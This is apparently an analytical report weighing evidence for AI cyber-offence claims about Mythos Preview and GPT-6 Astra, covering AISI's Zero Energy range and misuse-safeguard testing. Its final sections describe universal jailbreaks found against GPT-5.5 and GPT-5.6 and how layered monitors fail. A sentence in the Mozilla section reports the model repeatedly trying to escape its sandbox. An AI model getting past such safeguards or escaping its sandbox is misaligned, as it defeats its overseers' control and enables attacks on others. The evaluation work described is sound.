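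Epoch AI did its own analysis, but much of the data came from Anthropic. ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency, account for a lot of Mythos Preview's lead. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on the first two and helped to create SCONE-bench. Of these four sources, only the AISI results came from outsiders running the model themselves. Epoch AI had also tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic before the launch, but on general ability, not hacking specifically.

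It is therefore more certain that Mythos Preview was ahead than that its lead was exactly seven months. AISI's ranges and the verified ExploitBench results measure quite different things, and both show a large improvement over Opus 4.6. Together they are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at carrying out attacks and writing exploits than Anthropic's earlier models.

### A better search, or a bigger one?

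It is harder to tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in the public CVE catalogue. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

People also searched for vulnerabilities much more during those months. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own defensive programme, Daybreak.

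Someone who knows only that a model found a flaw cannot tell whether the model was better or had more attempts. Suppose an older model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, and a newer model has a 5% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance on each attempt. The newer model needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and the older model needs about 300, roughly five times as many.

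Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows that the number of attempts matters in practice. The search took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues did this with about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in open-source software. They ran each model once per entry point and graded the worst crash it caused. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview was therefore about twice as good at causing crashes, which are a sign of a flaw, and had a far greater advantage in exploiting flaws.

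In Anthropic's later figures, Mythos Preview appears to have a smaller lead over newer models. Epoch AI cites a version of the test in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. Unlike the CVE count, these comparisons control for the number of attempts, but they come from a private Anthropic test.

### What Mozilla and other partners reported

The most detailed public record of flaws found with Mythos Preview is for Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Firefox 150, which Mozilla released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

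Mozilla normally keeps such reports private for several months, but it published 12 of them early so that others could judge their quality. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the 423 security bugs its engineers fixed in April, up from the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, the total includes 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by other means such as fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

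On these figures, Mythos Preview accounted for around 300 fixes and other models for fewer than 40. Mozilla doesn't give the number of runs for each model, so their success rates can't be compared. It had also changed its methods. After fixing the flaws that Anthropic sent in February, its engineers built a system that told a model where to look, had it write a test to prove each flaw, and filtered out duplicates. They used Opus 4.6 first and then switched to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits the improvement to better models and better ways of using them, without saying how much each contributed.

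Mozilla rated 180 bugs as high severity, generally without writing exploits to test whether they could be used in an attack. It gives a bug this rating if the bug causes certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Most of these bugs would not be enough to break into Firefox on their own, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla's logs also show the model repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by a route that engineers had already closed.

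A count of CVE entries is a rough measure of how many bugs were found. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared entries, so three entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Some other browser makers don't create entries for bugs they find themselves.

The other partners' reports are less specific. Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. Amazon Web Services found Mythos Preview better than earlier models and said it had identified "additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code. Epoch AI cautions that these partners received free credits and aren't fully neutral. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so it benefits from reports of a new danger. Mozilla was a partner too, but it published enough detail for readers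 to check some of its account.

### Could small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, argued that such results depend more on the system around a model than on the model. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by giving eight small or inexpensive models the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. For the more subtle OpenBSD flaw, one small open model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it.

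These models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview, which had to find the fault among many files. Fort had already picked out the faulty function for them and explained what it did. AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also told the models which kind of arithmetic problem to consider. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether the models could search a whole program, but argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search automatically.

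Another objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and found that it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both the flawed and the repaired code. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one correctly cleared the repaired code every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw in it in all three runs. Detecting every real flaw means little if a model also often reports flaws in safe code.

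Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, used a method closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws but no hints, and none identified either flaw. This supports Anthropic, but a limited number of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic itself needed about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD.

AISLE responded to the criticism with a fuller experiment, described in *System Over Model*. The company put six models, some small and open, inside an automated scanner that had to detect known flaws and ignore repaired code. This was a better test, but AISLE built the scanner after the flaws became public, so the scanner still had an advantage over one searching for unknown flaws.

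AISLE's work makes it plausible that cheaper models could have found some of the same flaws within a good system, but it doesn't show that they would have. It provides little evidence against Anthropic's claim about exploits, because Fort only asked the models to describe how an attack might work and never ran one. Fort accepted that Mythos Preview might differ from other models in its ability to write exploits.

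### The curl result

The most famous evidence against Anthropic's claims comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says he was offered access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and then waited for weeks. In the end, someone else who had access used it to scan curl's code and sent Stenberg a report on 6 May.

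The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", and saw no sign that it was significantly better than earlier AI tools.

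Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg admits that the comparison is unfair because the earlier tools had the first chance to find the easy flaws. Epoch AI suggested that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

But by late May, curl's team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for the next release, and only one came from the Mythos Preview scan. AISLE says its own system later found six more. The scan must have missed some of these, either because the model was not much better than its rivals or because one scan by one person was not a thorough search. Stenberg had no control over how that person used the model, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

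Another batch of reports suggests that Anthropic's tools were better at finding mistakes in code than at identifying which ones were vulnerabilities. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 possible vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong.

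Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so this isn't a second test of Mythos Preview. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, these verdicts are a useful contrast to the 89% agreement Anthropic reported, because they come from the code's maintainers, whom Anthropic didn't pay to review it.

Unlike AISLE, Stenberg had no competing AI product to sell, but has worked on curl for almost thirty years and writes that criticism of it feels personal. A low count of flaws reflects well on curl, though Stenberg readily published the higher counts from other tools.

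### Claim by claim

| Anthropic's claim | Main outside evidence | Stakes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better than earlier models at exploits | AISI's ranges; ExploitBench | Anthropic ran the ExploitBench trials, but the benchmark's makers checked them | Confirmed, though the size of the lead is uncertain |
| Finds serious flaws in well-tested software | Mozilla's fixes and published bug reports | Mozilla was a Glasswing partner | Confirmed |
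| A leap in finding flaws | Rise in CVE entries; Mozilla; curl; AISLE | Partners had free credits; AISLE sells a rival system | Not established |
| Thousands of serious zero-days | Reviews by contractors; repairs by maintainers | Anthropic paid the contractors | Confirmed only in small part |
| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | Repairs to several of them | Most of the makers were partners | Not confirmed in full |
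| Better than all but the most skilled humans | Individual tests and expert opinions | Some of the experts worked for partners | Not tested directly |

The number of zero-days grew after the launch. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 6,202 of these were in open-source software, across more than 1,000 projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic's programme had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by early June, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them.

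A repair is good evidence that the maintainers considered a problem real, but it doesn't confirm how severe the problem was. The 97 repairs can't include Mozilla's 271, so outsiders had accepted more flaws than either figure alone, though still a small share of the ten thousand. Maintainers may eventually confirm many of the others, but outsiders could not examine them while Anthropic kept unrepaired flaws secret.

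Repairs to OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and Firefox support part of Anthropic's claim about vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Apple, Google and Microsoft make most of the others. All three had access to the model and could have confirmed the claim for their own products, but none of the partner reports that Epoch AI describes comes from them.

None of these tests compared Mythos Preview with a group of human experts doing the same work under the same conditions. AISI timed people on more than a third of its CTFs, but to estimate how difficult the tasks were. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's opinion is informed by hundreds of the model's findings, but it applies to one browser.

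Anthropic also said that its engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If true, this may matter more to the public than how the model compares with experts, because many more people could carry out serious attacks. AISI and the academic benchmarks measured what the model could do when professional testers used it, so Anthropic remains the only source for this claim.

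## What does success on a simulated network show?

AISI warned in April 2026 that its cyber ranges, which had no real defences, would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It also said it could not tell from those ranges whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI then began building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it.

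### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the network's security design. The protections include a separate computer for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically guards individual machines.

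AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own route through a network whose designers had tried to anticipate attacks. This makes a success more impressive, but if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no route to find.

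AISI told the models to take administrator control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time per success | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this does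 not compare the model with a human attacker.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. That may be partly because models have less need for research in a range with a planted route.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. In particular, they match the second of OpenAI's two conditions, that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. This support is valuable because AISI doesn't sell AI models, but AISI qualified it in several ways.

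### What each qualification changes

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results are not evidence that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. AISI had a pre-release version, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. These safeguards don't affect the claim about the model's ability, which concerns the model without them.

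The ability also matters to people who never use OpenAI's products. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects comparable hacking ability to reach open models in 2027. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't enforce safeguards.

Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given a team time to notice the attack and stop it. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models could rob a company with good round-the-clock monitoring. AISI says the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

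Tests by Irregular, which OpenAI hired to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, give a further reason for caution. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% against 85%) but apparently no better at evading detection (52% against 51% on short tasks). The NCSC also thinks that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable. But detection helps only if someone responds in time, and the models got past the automated defences, so it is of little help to an organisation with no security team.

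The third qualification is that an error in setting up the network gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold inside. This weakens the conclusion that they could break into such a network from outside. It also qualifies the statement that Zero Energy had no easy way in, since the error left an opening even though AISI had not planted one.

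The error casts much less doubt on the conclusion that the models could take over the network from a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even with the head start, so the head start wasn't enough by itself. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, and real attackers often start with one compromised laptop. In its next version, AISI plans to test the two abilities separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

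Zorz lists several further limits from AISI's technical report, and each narrows the result in a different way.

| Condition of the test | Conclusion it weakens | Conclusion it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI turned off one group of Windows protections, which worked badly on simulated computers | The models can beat Windows with all its defences on | They can beat the defences that were on |
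| The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026 | They can beat fully updated software | They can beat a network that is a few months behind |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | They could do the same at most companies | They can find their way around an unfamiliar network |
| The goal was administrator control of one group of systems | They can steal data or do lasting damage | They can gain the kind of control that often comes first |

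The network's small size could have hindered the models by giving them fewer ways in, or helped them by leaving less to explore. AISI notes that few organisations today run everything on their own premises.

These limits make it debatable whether Zero Energy was "hardened" in OpenAI's sense. It was much better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but it lacked some defences a careful company would have. Irregular, using its own standard, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. The AISI result is good evidence for OpenAI's rating if "hardened" means well designed and automatically protected, but much weaker evidence if it means fully updated and actively defended.

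The NCSC made a similar distinction in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the agency warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organisation today". But the agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's cyber security standards. That inference is reasonable because it goes from success on a harder target to success on easier ones. It is less well supported for attacks that start outside the network, which Zero Energy was meant to test but didn't.

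### How much can a dozen runs show?

The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so AISI repeats each test. It does only a few runs, so the results give a rough estimate of the model's true success rate.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" (first result) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" (early checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
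| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

These intervals come from the exact method, which excludes true rates that would make a result as high or as low as the observed one very unlikely. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 73.5%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 40, because 0.735¹² is about 0.025. Such a streak would be even rarer at lower rates, so 73.5% is the lower end of the interval. For three successes in ten runs, the method sets both ends this way. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten runs about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The exact method gives a wider interval than Wilson's formula, which gives 11% to 60% for the same result.

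The first two rows give almost no evidence about which model was better, because one more success for GPT-5.5 would have made them equal. The last two rows don't show which Astra model was better either. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%, which would still be a high success rate.

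Uncertainty about the success rate may matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a model with a rate of 30% has a 97% chance. Failed attempts on a simulated network cost only money, but on a real network they might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

The intervals also describe only chance variation on one network. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on Zero Energy. Repeating the test there a hundred times would move the bottom of the interval closer to 100%, but it would not show whether the models could take over a differently designed network. A few runs on each of several simulated networks would be more informative, but each new one takes months to build.

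Even so, the progress since April is too large to be explained by chance. The lowest plausible success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is higher than the highest plausible rate for the early Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", which AISI describes as a small and weakly defended network. The setup error could explain this only if it made Zero Energy easier than "The Last Ones", and Sol's failures make that unlikely. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

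### Why the budget matters

A range test ends when the model succeeds or the tester stops it. Every token costs money, but a model given more tokens can try more ideas and recover from more mistakes. A failure therefore shows only that the model didn't succeed within a particular budget of tokens, money or time.

Limits on tokens or time can change how many runs count as successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least six of the model's 12 successes would have counted as failures. With a 24-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would also have counted as failures. The models' abilities would have been the same, although a model that knew about a limit might have worked differently.

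AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol's failures are evidence that the newer models are better at this task, but don't show that Sol can't do it. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the successful models could also do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

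Raising the token budget usually means fewer runs. On "The Last Ones", AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 runs each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million. None of them completed the attack. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%, so that result alone would be weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack.

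AISI could partly make up for this by counting how many of the 32 steps each model had completed. A model that always stops at step 10 is probably further from success than one that reaches step 30. Zero Energy has no planted route, and so no ready-made list of steps, which makes it harder to tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

Spending more on a test can change an AI model's score, whereas an antivirus product either recognises a file or doesn't, and spending more on the scan seldom changes the answer. A model's score is therefore incomplete without the budget, which should be realistic for the attackers people are worried about. A typical success costs $168, which would deter very few of them, so a test that stopped at $50 would badly understate the danger.

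### How tests wear out

Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. Two models succeeded on every completed run, so a better model could not score higher. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The range can still distinguish models by time and cost, as it does with the two Astra models, and a future model could solve it even faster. But a cheaper success on the same network doesn't show that a model could succeed on a better-defended one.

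Other tests have become too easy just as quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless". Armadin sells attack testing by AI, so it benefits if the public tests look inadequate, but the published scores largely support Slater's account.

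A saturated test can hide a large difference between models. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but on the Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every attempt and Sol in none. The short tasks measured separate skills that both models already had, while the range required a model to combine them over many hours.

Testers can replace old tasks with new ones of the same kind. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of published browser flaws, but only 39.0% on a version OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from memorization of the older flaws, and some from the newer ones being harder. Either way, the rebuilt test could again distinguish between strong models.

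Antivirus laboratories constantly need new samples too, but criminals supply them every day at no charge, and each month's samples don't need to be harder than the last. Testers of AI models often need tasks that are harder as well as new. New tasks prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but if it can solve every task of a certain difficulty, more tasks of that difficulty won't show what else it can do.

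Harder tasks can be very expensive to create. Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such vulnerabilities, known as zero-days, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the governments of Russia and North Korea (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

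At those prices, a set of 41 flaws, the size of ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million. The flaws might not stay secret for long. Reporting them so that the software's makers can repair them would make them known, but withholding them would leave the public exposed. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers could also reveal the flaws to that company. Canal's figures are one firm's estimate, but they help explain why testers reuse published flaws despite knowing the drawbacks. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would save money but would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

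Companies can also write their own tests. Cisco did so for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". He suspected that uniformly high scores might mean companies were training on the public tests. Rivals would find it harder to train on a private benchmark, but Cisco is choosing the test for its own product, as Cylance did when it supplied customers with samples.

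### Evidence from real systems

No published study has scored a group of models on simulated networks and then tested how well they attacked a representative set of real ones, and few organisations would volunteer their networks for such a test. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from defenders.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public government code for vulnerabilities, with help from AISI and the NCSC. Each team built its own system. One passed the code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous one, and a person then checked the results. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then used models to investigate what the tools found.

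In a month, the teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. Some of the findings were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run commands. The government fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Paul Chichester, an NCSC official, said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that government was finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to discover.

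This is good evidence that the models' skill at finding flaws carries over to real code. It is much weaker evidence that they can attack a network, because the teams could read the source code, had experts to help, and were not trying to move through a defended system. Staff also already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections against them, and the account doesn't include the number of new ones. No one tested what experts would find in the same code without the models.

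The government concluded that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily be good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It also found that how people used a model mattered more than which model they chose, since many of the best models scanned code about equally well. A ranking based on simulated networks may therefore be a poor guide for a buyer who wants a model for defence.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. These cases confirm that models can enter systems outside a laboratory, but those systems were much easier targets than Zero Energy.

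Criminals' use of AI looks similar so far. In early November, officials could point to a surge in vulnerabilities found and repaired, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the attacks exploited new kinds of weakness, and that many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

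Those attacks resemble attacks on AISI's older, weakly defended ranges more than attacks on Zero Energy. The absence of more advanced attacks is only slight evidence that the Astra results don't carry over to real networks, because most criminals can't get an Astra model without its safeguards, and the NCSC might not recognise every attack that used one.

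## Can outsiders confirm that safeguards against misuse work?

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, but OpenAI's customers get the models with those safeguards on. To check the safeguards, a tester has to leave them on and try to get harmful help anyway. AISI has done this with models from several leading companies, and every result it has published includes a successful jailbreak. OpenAI reports much better figures for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't repeat the test behind the best-known figure.

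### Several layers of protection

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes four kinds of safeguard against cyber misuse:

- OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as help with stealing passwords.
- Separate monitoring software watches conversations. A fast program picks out those about cybersecurity, and a slower AI model then checks the answers and can block them.
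- If an account keeps triggering the monitors, OpenAI may review it, restrict it or ban it.
- Some riskier kinds of help are available only to defenders whose identity OpenAI has checked.

Testing only one layer of safeguards can give a very misleading impression of how well they work together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so its trained refusals gave almost no protection against this attack. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%. It fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but that result covers only a single attack that OpenAI already knew about.

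Multiplying the failure rates of individual safeguards doesn't reliably show how well they work together. Suppose that, when tested separately, trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a monitor stops 80%. If the two fail independently, only 2% of harmful requests get through. If the same requests tend to get past both, as many as 10% could get through.

Account bans are even harder to test. When AISI examined OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could study individual parts. This helps testers find weaknesses but prevents them from measuring how soon OpenAI would notice and ban a real attacker.

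### Six hours with GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak got the model to give prohibited help with every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* give the same account of the jailbreak, based on AISI's own statement.

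OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided". So when GPT-5.5 went on sale in April, AISI had not confirmed that the released safeguards would stop the jailbreak it had found or prevent its experts from quickly finding another.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards. It says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and confirmed. But OpenAI describes the campaigns separately from AISI's test, so this statement doesn't clearly cover AISI's jailbreak. It also shows only that OpenAI had closed the known gaps.

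As with Qihoo's antivirus product, the tester received a different version from the one customers got. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this, and it disclosed the problem in its system card even though doing so weakened its case. However, it didn't explain what was wrong with the configuration, so readers can't tell whether the fault weakened the safeguards, strengthened them, or stopped the test from working.

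Neither organisation appears to have published a later check of those safeguards. AISI's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, had listed none by late October. AISI could in principle have tested GPT-5.5 as an ordinary customer after its release, though without the inside information that OpenAI gives its testers.

The closest thing to a follow-up is AISI's work on the next model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before the launch, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

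Four private testing organisations also examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch. A reader who saw only that part of the system card would be far more reassured than one who also read AISI's prediction.

AISI's times for GPT-5.6 probably understate the work a criminal would need to do. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the safeguards had flagged. Real attackers have none of this. But they may have weeks to work, and once one of them finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

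### Are safeguards getting harder to beat?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This is progress, but the comparison covers only two models and concerns requests for help with biological weapons, not hacking. AISI reports that jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find. It suggests that companies can more easily prevent misuse in subjects with fewer harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, because defenders need to study the same flaws and malicious programs as attackers.

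Getting past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards took six hours, close to the seven for the better-defended model in AISI's biological test. This doesn't establish that cyber safeguards have nearly caught up, because the requests were different and the testers may not have had the same access. It's also unclear whether GPT-5.6's safeguards took more effort to get past, since OpenAI says only that this "often" happened within hours.

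More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still useful because they can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives defenders time to prepare. On that view, the time and skill needed to beat a safeguard matter more than whether someone eventually does.

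### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

In its 1 September announcement of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explained how the tests worked two days later, in Astra's system card. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for Sol, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

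The choice of requests could explain part of the gap between the older and newer models' scores. OpenAI used AI models as attackers and told them to write requests that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected the older models to do badly, and says their scores don't represent how they perform in ordinary use. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak but with different inputs, the second will look much safer when a tester uses only inputs that worked on the first.

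As a sensible precaution, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker model that it had not used to create training material for Astra. But the results table combines both halves, so readers can't see whether Astra did worse against the unfamiliar attacker.

A second test provides better evidence of improvement. The attackers, which OpenAI had not used in training, could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models, which suggests that its resistance has improved, though not necessarily by as much as the jump from 59% to 91.5% implies.

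Outsiders can't repeat the 91.5% test. OpenAI hasn't included the requests in its system card, with good reason, since publishing them would give attackers ready-made jailbreaks. It also ran the test on the model alone, without the monitors that protect the public product, so a customer who obtained the requests would be testing a different system.

The figure could understate the protection in customers' versions because the monitors were missing. It could also overstate that protection, because the requests were fixed and real attackers adapt. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of getting through within eight attempts and an 83% chance within 20. Real attempts aren't independent, and the monitors or an account ban might stop the attacker early. But once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the chance that the next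 request is refused falls far below 91.5%.

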